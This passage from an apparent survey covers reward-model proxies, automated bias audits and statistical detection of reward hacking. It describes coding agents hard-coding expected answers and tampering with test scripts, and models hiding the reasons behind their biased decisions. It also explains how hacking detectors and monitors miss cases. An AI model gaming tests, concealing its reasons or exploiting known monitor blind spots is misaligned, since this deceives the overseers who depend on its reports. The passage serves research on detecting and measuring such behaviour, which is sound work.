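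When a language model trains against this reward, it learns to pad its answers. Length no longer reflects quality, but the reward model still scores longer answers higher. Optimisation itself breaks the link between length and quality by exploiting it, whereas an unusual outbreak broke the link between winter searches and flu.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, simulated this with a hidden variable, user engagement, that affects both quality and length:

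```
engagement → quality → human preference
engagement → length  → learned reward
quality → noisy measure of quality → learned reward
```

In the causal diagram, no arrow runs from length to human preference, so changing length alone does not change what people want. But when Fokoué used regression to predict preference from length and the noisy measure of quality, length got a weight of about 0.53, because it carries information about quality that the noisy measure misses. Adding 10 units of padding would therefore raise the reward by about 5.3 without changing the target. More data would only make the estimate of 0.53 more precise.

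Fokoué's remedy removes the part of both preference and measured quality that length can predict, and bases the reward on what remains. The weight on length is then about zero. This requires someone to know in advance that length is irrelevant, and it assumes that the ratings record what people really want. If raters prefer long answers just because they are long, length has a causal effect on the ratings, and a causal analysis will find it.

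Other methods try to avoid naming the irrelevant features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models a prompt and answer as affecting the reward through two sets of factors, those that people care about and irrelevant ones such as length or flattery. The method splits the reward model's internal representation into a part for each set and calculates the reward from the first part only. It also trains the second part to contain nothing that predicts preferences. The paper reports less sensitivity to length and flattery, and better performance after RLHF.

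The method assumes that training can separate the two kinds of factor, but it sorts information largely by whether that information predicts preferences. In a biased dataset, length does predict preferences, so information about length could end up in the part that determines the reward.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how well a program can reconstruct the prompt from the answer. Padding and flattery fit almost any prompt, so they should not improve the reconstruction. The measure ranked good answers above versions rewritten in a different style 87.7% of the time. It did not distinguish the answers people preferred from the ones they rejected, so Lu and colleagues use it only to supplement human ratings. Adding it raised the reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark from 83.22% to 86.83%,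 and best-of-n sampling chose shorter answers that also won more comparisons after an adjustment for length.

Lu and colleagues' theory assumes that irrelevant features are independent of the prompt and simply add to the content. Real answers do not always fit this assumption. For example, a request for a proof calls for a longer answer than a request for a date. A proper refusal of a dangerous request can also look off-topic, so they switch their correction off when it disagrees too strongly with the human label.

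Removing one known fault in a proxy may also leave others for the optimiser to exploit. In the 2024 work on training without a reward model, correcting for length did not stop performance from declining and may have made the decline worse.

### Trade-offs without any noise

Optimising a proxy can also lower the target even without measurement error. Suppose a system has 2 units of effort available. A unit of content takes 2 units of effort and a unit of polish takes 1. The target is content alone, but the proxy is content plus polish. At first the system increases both together, until it has two-thirds of a unit of each and no effort left. From then on it can raise the proxy only by giving up content for polish. It ends with 2 units of polish and no content, so the proxy has risen from 1.33 to 2 while the target has fallen from 0.67 to 0.

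*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains why optimising a proxy can lower the true reward in reinforcement learning. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies then form a shape with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises the true reward at first. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. The risk grows with each further turn and is lower when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

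Researchers optimised proxies in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees. The proxies ranged from nearly correct to unrelated to the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That figure depends on their choice of worlds and proxies, so it does not estimate how often the problem occurs in large AI systems.

Karwowski and colleagues also proved that stopping early can avoid the decline if developers know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Nobody knows this angle for complex goals. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot predict where the decline will begin and should therefore limit optimisation on principle. Gao and colleagues' prediction is a partial counterexample, since they extended a curve from 1,000 candidates to 60,000, but they could do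 this only because they had a gold score for every answer. The argument for limiting optimisation on principle is strongest where developers cannot measure the target even occasionally.

### When an imperfect proxy still helps

Optimising a flawed proxy is often better than not optimising at all. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, so moderate optimisation improved it. In most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the true reward never declined as optimisation increased.

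Searching hard is also safe in the value-plus-error model when the errors are independent and light-tailed. In the first example, half of the winner's score was error, but increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to a million still raised the winner's true value from 2.3 to 3.4.

Developers can sometimes make the errors lighter-tailed by capping the reward, but a cap can create a new problem. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system whose capped reward would leave it indifferent between a large loss and a ruinous one.

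Heavy tails can even help if they are in the true value being scored. When a few candidates are vastly better than the rest and the scorer rarely makes errors of that size, a very high score nearly always means a very good candidate. Optimisation can also work well for formal mathematical proofs, because a computer can check every step. Even if a search tries millions of proofs, any proof that passes is a real one, as long as the checker is sound and the theorem is stated correctly.

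## Can an automated search for a model's biases limit its own false discoveries?

No proof checker can verify that a model hires fairly or gives honest advice, so developers have to look for its faults. Language models can now do much of this work by proposing hundreds of possible biases and helping to test each one. Such a search will turn up some false biases by chance, and correcting for multiple testing can limit how many. But to show that a model relies on a feature of its input, an auditor has to change that feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

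### Changing one thing in an application

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, describe an automated audit of models that make yes-or-no decisions and explain their reasoning. They wanted to find biases that the explanations leave out. By "bias" they mean any systematic effect on decisions, fair or unfair. The audit has five steps:

1. A program sorts the inputs, such as loan applications, into 10 groups and takes 3 from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs, but none of the decisions, and proposes concepts that might matter, such as the applicant's gender.
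2. For each concept, a second language model writes two versions of every application, one that adds the concept and one that removes or reverses it.
3. A third model checks a sample of the pairs. If more than a quarter of them differ in other ways that could affect the decision, the program drops the concept.
4. The audited model decides on both versions, and a statistical test compares the decisions.
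5. If the model often gives the concept as a reason (in more than 30% of cases), the program drops it, because the bias is not hidden.

The test, McNemar's, uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs differ, 65 in favour of women and 35 in favour of men, so the acceptance rates are 3 percentage points apart. If gender had no effect, random variation in the model's answers would favour each side about equally, and the probability of a split at least this uneven (the p-value) would be about 0.003. That is low enough for a single test but not for a search through 90 concepts, where the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/90, or about 0.0006.

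The program starts with about 200 applications and adds more in stages. To allow for these repeated checks, the early thresholds are much stricter. With 90 concepts, a result has to be about 3.5 standard errors from zero once all the data are in, but 4.5 when 60% are in and 8.9 when 15% are in. The program also abandons a concept if its simulated chance of ever reaching significance is below 1%. Abandoned concepts still count towards the Bonferroni correction. The stopping rules cut the cost of the study by about a third, to roughly $5,000.

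### Biases in seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues audited seven language models from 2025 on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, testing concepts on 766 to 2,500 inputs each. They found 52 significant biases that the models rarely mentioned. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. Some examples:

| Decision | Model | Favoured version | Difference in acceptance rate |
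|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Female candidate | 5.1 points |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Speaks Spanish | 4.0 points |
| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 points |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Fluent English | 4.8 points |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 points |
| Admission | Gemma 3 12B | Name associated with an ethnic minority | 5.8 points |

In the religion test, the two versions of an application could differ by one sentence about the applicant's faith. Claude Sonnet 4 gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair, it called the applicant's debts too high in one version and acceptable in the other, although the figures were identical.

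Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. The 52 results include several versions of the same concept, so there are fewer than 52 distinct biases.

The Bonferroni correction applies to each combination of model and task separately. With a 5% error rate for each of the 21 combinations, about one could be expected to show a false bias by chance. About a third of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. This is less worrying than it looks because the intervals are calculated as if the two sets of decisions were independent samples, while the significance test accounts for their pairing.

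The correction made a difference in a separate audit of Gemma 2 9B with 281 concepts. Preferences for female and African-American loan applicants had p-values of 0.003 and 0.002, low enough to pass an ordinary test but too high for the corrected threshold of 0.00018. Arcuschin and colleagues reported one financial factor as significant with a p-value of 0.001, although that was also too high for their threshold.

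Some automated searches have no such threshold. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) looks for biases in language models that judge which of two answers is better. Starting from seven known biases, a stronger model proposes new ones and rewrites the wrong answers to trigger them. *BIASSCOPE* confirms a new bias if the judge's error rate rises at all, so a rewrite with no real effect would pass nearly half the time. The search confirmed 14 to 48 biases per judge. Error rates rose by an average of 6.9 points, which suggests that many of these biases are real, but this average is probably too high because it was measured on the same questions used to select the biases.

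### What an edit adds to a correction

Suppose an auditor looked only at past loan decisions and found that a model approved more applicants from minority religions. The only reason might be that those applicants had higher incomes, and correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove that confounding. If the auditor instead adds a sentence about religion to an application and leaves the income unchanged, income cannot explain any change in the model's decision.

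Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the audit could find known biases by telling a model to favour certain applicants and conceal it. The audit found 34 of 40 such biases, all in the right direction. It missed the other six because the program wrongly classified them as mentioned by the model. This experiment measures how often the audit misses a bias, but not how often it reports a false one. An auditor could measure false reports by running the audit on pairs of applications that differ only in irrelevant wording.

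In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied the difference between a pattern in the data and a pattern that a model uses. They audited text classifiers, including two that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposed 625 patterns and wrote each as a short piece of code, such as a check for "never" in the second sentence. Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty code, then tested 172 patterns for a correlation with the correct labels, using the Benjamini-Hochberg method at a 5% false discovery rate. They repeated the test on held-out examples and kept ten patterns.

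A language model then rewrote sentences to remove each pattern without changing the correct label. A pattern counted as exploited if removing it significantly lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label, by more than 3 points on average. The BERT classifier exploited nine of the ten patterns, and the RoBERTa classifier exploited six. Both had trained on the same data, so examining the correlations alone could not have revealed this difference.

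The pattern most strongly tied to a label, in which the first sentence contains a word like "always" and the second a word like "never", did not pass the test on either classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation need not affect a model. However, the test was probably too weak to settle the question. They had only 27 usable pairs for this pattern, and removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing either of two patterns that passed.

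The results for film reviews are clearer. Words such as "terrible" and "excellent" were strongly correlated with the labels, but removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than 1 point on average, and none of the 13 patterns passed the test. The rewritten reviews had to stay as positive or negative as before, so BERT could still rely on the rest of the text.

### When the search finds nothing

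Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals were strongly associated with one of the two labels. In another subset, length and formatting were associated with rejected answers. They did not test whether any reward model relied on these patterns.

In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. If all 95 were worthless, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would have flagged nearly five on average, so the empty result shows that the procedure can return nothing when its candidates fail. It doesn't rule out exploitable patterns in the subset. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that there may be patterns their code cannot express, such as a difference in style. The subset may also contain too few examples to reveal a weak pattern, and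 a reward model could have learned a fault from other data.

An empty result can also depend on what the audit looks for. Arcuschin and colleagues found no hidden biases in Grok 4.1 Fast's admission decisions, but their program had dropped 69 of the 79 concepts at the start because Grok often mentioned them. In one explanation, Grok wrote that a name suggested a minority background and would add "diversity value".

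### Screening a model's internal features

Auditors can also search a model's internal activity, using a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It rewrites this activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these features seem to represent recognisable concepts, so researchers look for the ones most active when a concept is present.

One autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model, has 32,768 features. Testing all of them against one concept at the 5% level would produce about 1,600 false hits if none were related to it. The features also overlap, so a feature may correlate with the concept only because a related feature does.

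Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to solve both problems with *knockoffs*. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features. The program that makes it never sees the labels, so it carries no information about them beyond what the real features contain. A statistical model then predicts the labels from all the features and knockoffs together. Each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight:

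W = |weight of feature| − |weight of knockoff|

A feature that adds no information is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with scores below −t is therefore an estimate of how many worthless ones have scores above t. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the method picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.10

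Enkhbayar applied this method to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. It selected 129 features with a threshold of 0.158, so at most 11 features can have scored at least 0.158 lower than their knockoffs.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features tested carry real information about sentiment and the rest do not. The test doesn't show that the rest carry none, because a feature can miss the threshold for lack of data. Enkhbayar also tested only the 512 most active features, less than 2% of the total. The 10% limit on the false discovery rate depends on knockoffs that imitate the real features accurately, and Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution. Features that are inactive most of the time are not normally distributed, so the actual rate could be above 10%.

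### Features that correlate and features that matter

Even a perfect correction for selection errors would not show what happens if someone switches a feature off. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that correlations generally cannot determine this. Ordinary prompts produce only certain combinations of internal activity. Switching a feature off can create a combination that no prompt produced, and the data place no limit on how the model will respond to it. The paper notes that methods for controlling selection errors, including Enkhbayar's, do not test this.

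One example uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which a model completes with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Switching off the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3%. This example was chosen after the analysis to illustrate the gap between correlation and effect, but there were large gaps in all four models tested.

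*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) compares the two kinds of evidence. Its first test, for *enrichment*, passes a feature if some word is more than four times as common where the feature is active as it is in general. As a control, the researchers ran the test on 16 features with no real meaning, including random directions and scrambled versions of real features, and none passed.

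They then took the 150 most enriched features from each of four autoencoders and subtracted each feature from the model's internal activity, a procedure called *ablation*. If a feature helps the model predict its associated word, removing it should worsen predictions of that word more than other predictions. For comparison, they also ablated features that were about equally active but associated with different words.

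Of the 405 features with enough data, 45% passed the ablation test, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. Chance cannot explain such a gap, so enrichment is informative. But the enrichment test, which made no errors on null features, still accepted many features whose supposed role the ablation test did not confirm.

The other 55% may still be relevant. The researchers checked the ablation test on directions they expected to affect a particular word. In the smaller of two language models, the test detected 90% of these directions and confirmed 40% of the enriched features. In the larger model, removing the chosen directions often had the wrong effect, so a failed test there is harder to interpret. Switching features on where they were normally inactive supported 65% of them. Some features may affect the model in ways that only one of these interventions can reveal.

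### Hypotheses that nobody recorded or proposed

A correction for multiple testing covers only the hypotheses on record. An auditor who reruns the search with new instructions until it finds something has tested more concepts than the final run shows. Automation makes this easier to manage because a program can log every concept it tries. An auditor who has lost count can follow Ravuru and Srivastava and repeat the test on unused held-out data.

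Another weakness is that language models tend to propose familiar ideas. The instructions in Arcuschin and colleagues' audit drew attention to protected attributes, and most of the biases it found concern gender or race. Earlier researchers had found both kinds in the same hiring data. The preferences for Spanish, fluent English and formal writing were new.

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, compares this problem to searching for lost keys only under a streetlight. His method for analysing texts treats each feature of a sparse autoencoder as a hypothesis. It tests about 10,000 at once, with a correction that limits the chance of more than a chosen number of false discoveries. A language model describes only the features that pass, so nobody has to think of a concept before testing it. Researchers also have few choices to make, and they can preregister them.

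A wider search loses little statistical power. Going from 90 concepts to 10,000 raises the Bonferroni threshold from about 3.5 to 4.6 standard errors, and an auditor could recover the lost power with about 60% more pairs. The main expense is running the model on edited inputs, which accounted for about 70% of Arcuschin and colleagues' costs. Screening internal features avoids this expense because a single pass measures all of them, but it yields only correlations.

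### Edits that change too much

An edit can also change something other than the intended concept. Like a scorer fault, this error recurs across pairs, so more data will not fix it. Arcuschin and colleagues' quality check removed 42% of the proposed concepts for this reason. For example, one edit meant to change the prestige of a candidate's university also replaced a bachelor's degree with a lower qualification.

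All three versions of a concept about résumé length failed the check because the shorter résumés also left out achievements. The audit therefore could not test for a preference for length, one of the best-known faults in reward models. The check is also imperfect, since the language model's ratings on a five-point scale differed from a human's by more than one point for 20% of pairs.

Even a clean edit can have an effect with more than one explanation. A preference for Spanish speakers might reflect their language skills or their ethnic group. Arcuschin and colleagues tested other languages on four models, using 200 pairs for each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect, which suggests that ethnicity plays a part. However, the samples were small, and none of the results remained significant after the full correction.

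### Small biases

Strict thresholds miss small effects. If an audit uses 1,600 pairs and a threshold of 0.001, and decisions differ in 20% of pairs, it has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 4.6 percentage points. It has only about a 7% chance of detecting a bias of 2 points. Auditors who can check many leads by hand could control the false discovery rate instead.

Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because the audit suppresses borderline results. That suppression is a good reason to think they missed some biases, but not a reason to think the biases they found are larger than measured. In the example above, an effect must measure at least 3.7 points to pass. A true bias of 2 points that passed would measure about 4.2 on average, more than twice its real size. Hu and Tang found the same overstatement in self-improving systems. Testing the selected concepts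 again on new applications would remove it.

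## What can statistics contribute to catching reward hacking?

An audit for biases measures how a model behaves on average, but catching reward hacking often means judging a single program or run. The usual warning signs are a score that drops on held-out tests, a score that seems too high for honest work, and an alarm from a trained detector. Statistics can show how often honest work would produce each sign. Proving that a particular result was a hack usually takes other evidence, such as the program's code.

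### Programs that fail the held-out tests

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a setting where cheating was easy. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, test cases and the script that ran them, and it could read and edit every file. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. They counted a solution as a hack if the agent wrote expected answers into its program or tampered with the tests. They classed "heuristic" solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the general problem, as a separate category of misbehaviour.

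On the 145 problems with sound tests, human reviewers confirmed hacks in 0.7% of solutions from OpenAI's Codex, 0.7% from Google's Gemini CLI and 2.1% from Anthropic's Claude Code. Another 20.7% of Claude Code's solutions were heuristic. The tests for the other nine problems contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers, and the hacking rates on those problems were 44% for Codex, 22% for Gemini CLI and 33% for Claude Code.

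The held-out tests were a poor guide to which solutions were hacks. Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Another seven hacks did not fit this pattern. Four of them passed every test, including one where the agent had altered the test script but still written a correct program. The other three failed the visible tests.

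Honest mistakes can produce a gap between visible and held-out test results because an agent keeps working until the visible tests pass. Suppose a program has a bug that affects 5% of possible test cases. It has a 36% chance of passing all 20 visible tests and a 40% chance of failing at least one of 10 held-out tests, so about one such program in seven will show a gap. Nearly four-fifths of those will fail exactly one held-out test, whereas a program that stores the answers to the visible tests will fail almost all 10. All four honest solutions in Gabor and colleagues' study failed exactly one held-out test.

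The size of the gap between public and held-out scores is more informative than its existence. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents data-modelling tasks with shortcuts that worked only on the public test data. About 70% of honest runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data. In the task scored by accuracy, the median drop was 0.5 percentage points for honest runs and 25 points for hacked ones. However, the language models that labelled runs as honest or hacked had seen the held-out scores, so this difference partly reflects how they chose the labels.

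Even a large gap may only mean that a model is bad at programming. *SpecBench* (2026) uses the gap to measure reward hacking in long coding tasks and finds larger gaps for weaker models. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, so the gap may largely reflect how well each model can write a general solution. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn that a gap alone is not evidence of hacking, because ordinary bugs and incomplete solutions also cause gaps.

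More held-out tests would measure the gap more precisely but would not reveal its cause, whereas reading the program often does. When GPT-5 read the final programs in Gabor and colleagues' study, it missed no known hacks and raised one false alarm on the problems with sound tests. In the puzzles that Khalifa and colleagues designed, an agent can pass with a wrong answer only by altering the puzzle or its test, so comparing the files before and after a run shows whether the agent did so.

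Experiments can also help, because removing a trick should lower a score that depends on it. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the passages in their optimised prompts that described hacks. The reward fell, while a separate measure of the true goal rose. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a similar check on GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Two language models agreed that six unusually fast kernels were hacks, but a manual review cleared two of them. The other four exploited knowledge of the test inputs. When the researchers had models rewrite the kernels without seeing those inputs, the hacks no longer worked.

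### Scores that seem too high

In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) used language models to improve algorithms over many rounds. In one task, the algorithm had to move data between cloud-computing providers as cheaply as possible, and its score was 1/(1 + cost in dollars). The researchers noticed that some algorithms were misusing the evaluation code to choose their answers. Legitimate algorithms levelled off at about 0.010, a cost of $99, while hacked ones typically scored above 0.015, a cost of less than about $66. The researchers therefore discarded every result above 0.015.

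They chose this cut-off after inspecting the results. A simulation could set a cut-off in advance, much as random targets did for Google Correlate. Researchers would run the whole search many times in conditions where the known hacks could not work and record the highest score from each run. The cut-off would be the value that only 5% of these scores exceed.

The simulated searches would have to test as many candidates as the real one. Suppose 95% of simulated searches stay below the threshold. If the candidates are independent, an honest search with 100 times as many would stay below it with a probability of only 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so it would almost always set off a false alarm.

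A simulated ceiling shows how well honest searches have done so far, so a real breakthrough would exceed it. An algorithm that honestly moved the data for $60 would score 0.016, and the filter would discard it along with the hacks. A stronger model might also exceed a ceiling set by weaker ones, so a score above the ceiling is a better reason to inspect the program than to reject it. The filter would also miss a hack that raised the score only to 0.012.

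For some tasks, researchers can calculate a limit that no honest program should beat. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, do this for GPU kernels:

minimum time = max(operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second)

If a kernel appears to run faster than this limit, Lin and colleagues inspect it for hacking and check the calculation. The calculation uses only the size of the data, so it can be wrong if a legitimate kernel saves time by exploiting repeated values. Most hacks can stay within the limit, so the researchers also test for tampering and have a language model read the code. They flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions as hacks.

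A ceiling is no help with pass-or-fail tests, where an honest program can get full marks.

### How many alarms are correct?

A detector gives each run a suspicion score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Researchers often summarise its performance with the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen hacked run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

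In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined material from eleven public datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 examples. They tested six general-purpose language models as detectors on about 5,000 of these, and the best had an AUC of 0.962. At the same threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.2% for one model to 35.3% for another. Four stronger models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets in which agents used tools over many steps, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. Those datasets differ from the others in several ways, so the number of steps may not be the cause. But long runs with tools are what developers most need to monitor.

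In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a much smaller detector on a laptop. It caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 71% for language-model judges given the same information. They estimate that the detector costs about a ten-thousandth as much per run. It relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, and without that text it caught only 9% of hacks.

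These rates do not show how likely an alarm is to be correct, because that also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs contain hacks. The small detector will catch 83 of the 100 hacked runs and raise false alarms on 5% of the 9,900 honest ones, or 495. The share of alarms that are correct is

83 / (83 + 495) ≈ 14%

The result changes greatly with the base rate:

| Runs that contain hacks | Hacks caught per 10,000 runs | False alarms per 10,000 runs | Alarms that are correct |
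|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 83 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 830 | 450 | 65% |
| 33% | 2,739 | 335 | 89% |

About a third of the runs in the detector's dataset contained hacks, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be correct there. Agents hack much less often in some other settings. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 coding runs when the instructions didn't encourage them. Khalifa and colleagues found hacks in about 1.2% of the passing solutions they collected from OpenAI's o4-mini. But the rate was 57% in Prasad and colleagues' tasks, so no single base rate applies everywhere.

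An alarm can save a lot of work even if only 14% of the runs it flags are hacks. A reviewer would read 578 runs instead of 10,000 and find 83 of the 100 hacks. But the alarm would be a poor basis for punishing a model automatically, since most of the punished runs would be honest.

Other kinds of monitoring have the same problem. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports that language models used to detect hidden manipulation lose most of their precision when only 5% of cases contain it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879 that would raise 12 false alarms for every correct one if 2% of runs contained attacks. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. A false-alarm rate measured on easy cases can therefore be much lower than the rate in real use.

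### Stricter thresholds

If 1% of runs are hacked, a detector that catches 83% of hacks needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for nine in ten alarms to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest runs, even if none of them triggers a false alarm. Belenky and colleagues' test set had 690 runs in total.

Jiang and colleagues have a detector that might come close. It combines a coding agent's internal activity during writing with features of the finished files, and has an average AUC of 0.997. If the scores for hacks and non-hacks followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would still catch about 79% of hacks, and 89% of alarms would be correct if 1% of runs were hacks. The detector might do worse in practice, because the AUC compares runs on the same problem and a monitor would need one threshold for all problems.

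The detector was trained on part of a set of 173,561 runs, most of them labelled by a language model. In an audit of 305 test runs, 97% of the labels matched the audit's findings. That is good agreement, but label errors could easily outnumber the false alarms of a detector that makes one mistake in a thousand.

The labels record whether the agent attempted a shortcut, even if the attempt failed. If they marked only runs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, the detector would learn to treat failed attempts as honest work, along with 150 runs in which the agent took a shortcut but its program passed the hidden tests.

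### Screening millions of runs

A developer who screens a million runs performs a million tests. If 1% of the runs involve reward hacking, the small detector, at a 5% false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag 49,500 honest runs. A Bonferroni correction that limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of 5 in 100 million per run. Checking that the detector meets that rate would require tens of millions of honest runs.

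Controlling the false discovery rate is more realistic. An auditor can convert a suspicion score into a p-value by counting the share of known honest runs that score at least as high, then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg method. Suppose the auditor accepts 10% false alarms among the flagged runs and the detector still catches 8,300 of the 10,000 hacks. It will flag about 9,220 runs, and the p-value threshold will be

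9,220 × 0.10 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0009

This is the same 0.09% as in the base-rate calculation. The required false-alarm rate depends on the share of runs that contain hacks, not on the total number of runs. However, a detector this strict would probably catch far fewer than 83% of hacks.

A second check on the flagged runs would help if its errors were independent of the first detector's. Applying another detector with the same error rates to the 578 alarms above would leave about 69 correct alarms and 25 false ones, or 73% correct. But independence is a strong assumption, because the same unusual but legitimate code can mislead both detectors. This happened in *KernelBench-Verified*, where two language models both misjudged two kernels.

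Multiplicity also arises within a single run. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents 169 hacked runs by AI research agents, with a median of 264 commands per run but only one command that was part of a hack. If a monitor checked each command separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, it would raise at least one false alarm in 93% of honest runs of that length.

### When did training go wrong?

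Developers who find that a model is using a shortcut may want to know when it started, so that they can return to an earlier version. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an AI agent could identify that point from the training records. They trained a small language model to follow instructions or answer health questions, while a second model scored its answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. In each run, they added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise for the answer itself. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, so they could tell when the model began to exploit it.

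The model learned the shortcut in six of eight runs, between step 68 and step 478. On the instruction task, it learned to use the favoured words by step 116 but didn't learn self-praise until step 478. At the start of training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers and self-praise was more common in poor ones, so ordinary training may have encouraged the first shortcut and discouraged the second.

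The auditing agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, proposed a feature that had changed, counted how often the feature appeared and narrowed down when the increase began. The best version found the shortcut in all six runs, and its estimated start differed from the reference date by an average of 20 steps. Two monitors that judged each step separately missed the shortcut in three runs. A single answer that praises itself may look normal, and the problem shows only when such answers become more common.

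All six runs in this comparison contained a shortcut, so the results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Running the agent on training with no added bonus would measure how often it mistakes chance changes for hacking.

### Planting hacks to find out what a detector misses

Null cases measure false alarms, but a detector that never raises an alarm would pass every null test. To measure how many hacks a detector misses, researchers need runs that they know contain hacks. Ordinary runs rarely come with a full list of their hacks. Gabor and colleagues spot-checked some of the solutions that no method had flagged, then assumed that all unflagged solutions were honest, so their counts leave out any hack that every method missed.

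Prasad and colleagues planted opportunities to hack and left seven agents to decide whether to use them. In the first task, records from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up part of the answer. In the second, the training data contained near-copies of the test items. In the third, every label was a coin flip, so no method could be expected to exceed 50% on new data. Language-model judges classified 82.5% of runs on the first task as hacks, 72.5% on the second and 16.3% on the third. Warning the agents against such shortcuts reduced the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

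Luck and exploitation can be hard to tell apart in the coin-flip task, which has no real pattern to learn but includes a planted opportunity to hack. Its smallest version has 20 public test items. An agent that tries 100 unrelated models will probably find one that gets 15 or 16 right, even though none has any predictive ability. Whether keeping that model counts as hacking depends on what the agent knew and reported. The two judges disagreed most on this task, with one classifying 11.7% of runs as hacks and the other 21.0%.

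Researchers can also write hacked runs themselves, but these may differ from honest runs in irrelevant ways. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), the artificial hacks had a median length of 805 words, compared with about 1,080 for honest examples, so a detector could score well partly by measuring length. Belenky and colleagues found a similar problem in runs where someone had told the agent to hack. A simple classifier using only the words in the first two actions had an AUC of about 0.97, because the instruction was still visible. They replaced these runs with versions that another model had rewritten to hide the instruction, but also had to exclude the 34% of those that still seemed to refer to it.

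A detector that learns such clues has learned a spurious correlation, and testing it on more examples made in the same way will not expose the mistake. Natural hacks provide a better check, which is why *Aligning Autoresearch* includes 41 of them alongside 128 artificial ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes another option: building in opportunities to hack, so that a program can check automatically whether the agent takes them. The agent produces the hack itself, and the label does not depend on anyone's judgement.

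With both null cases and known hacks, an auditor can estimate how common hacking is even when most individual alarms are wrong:

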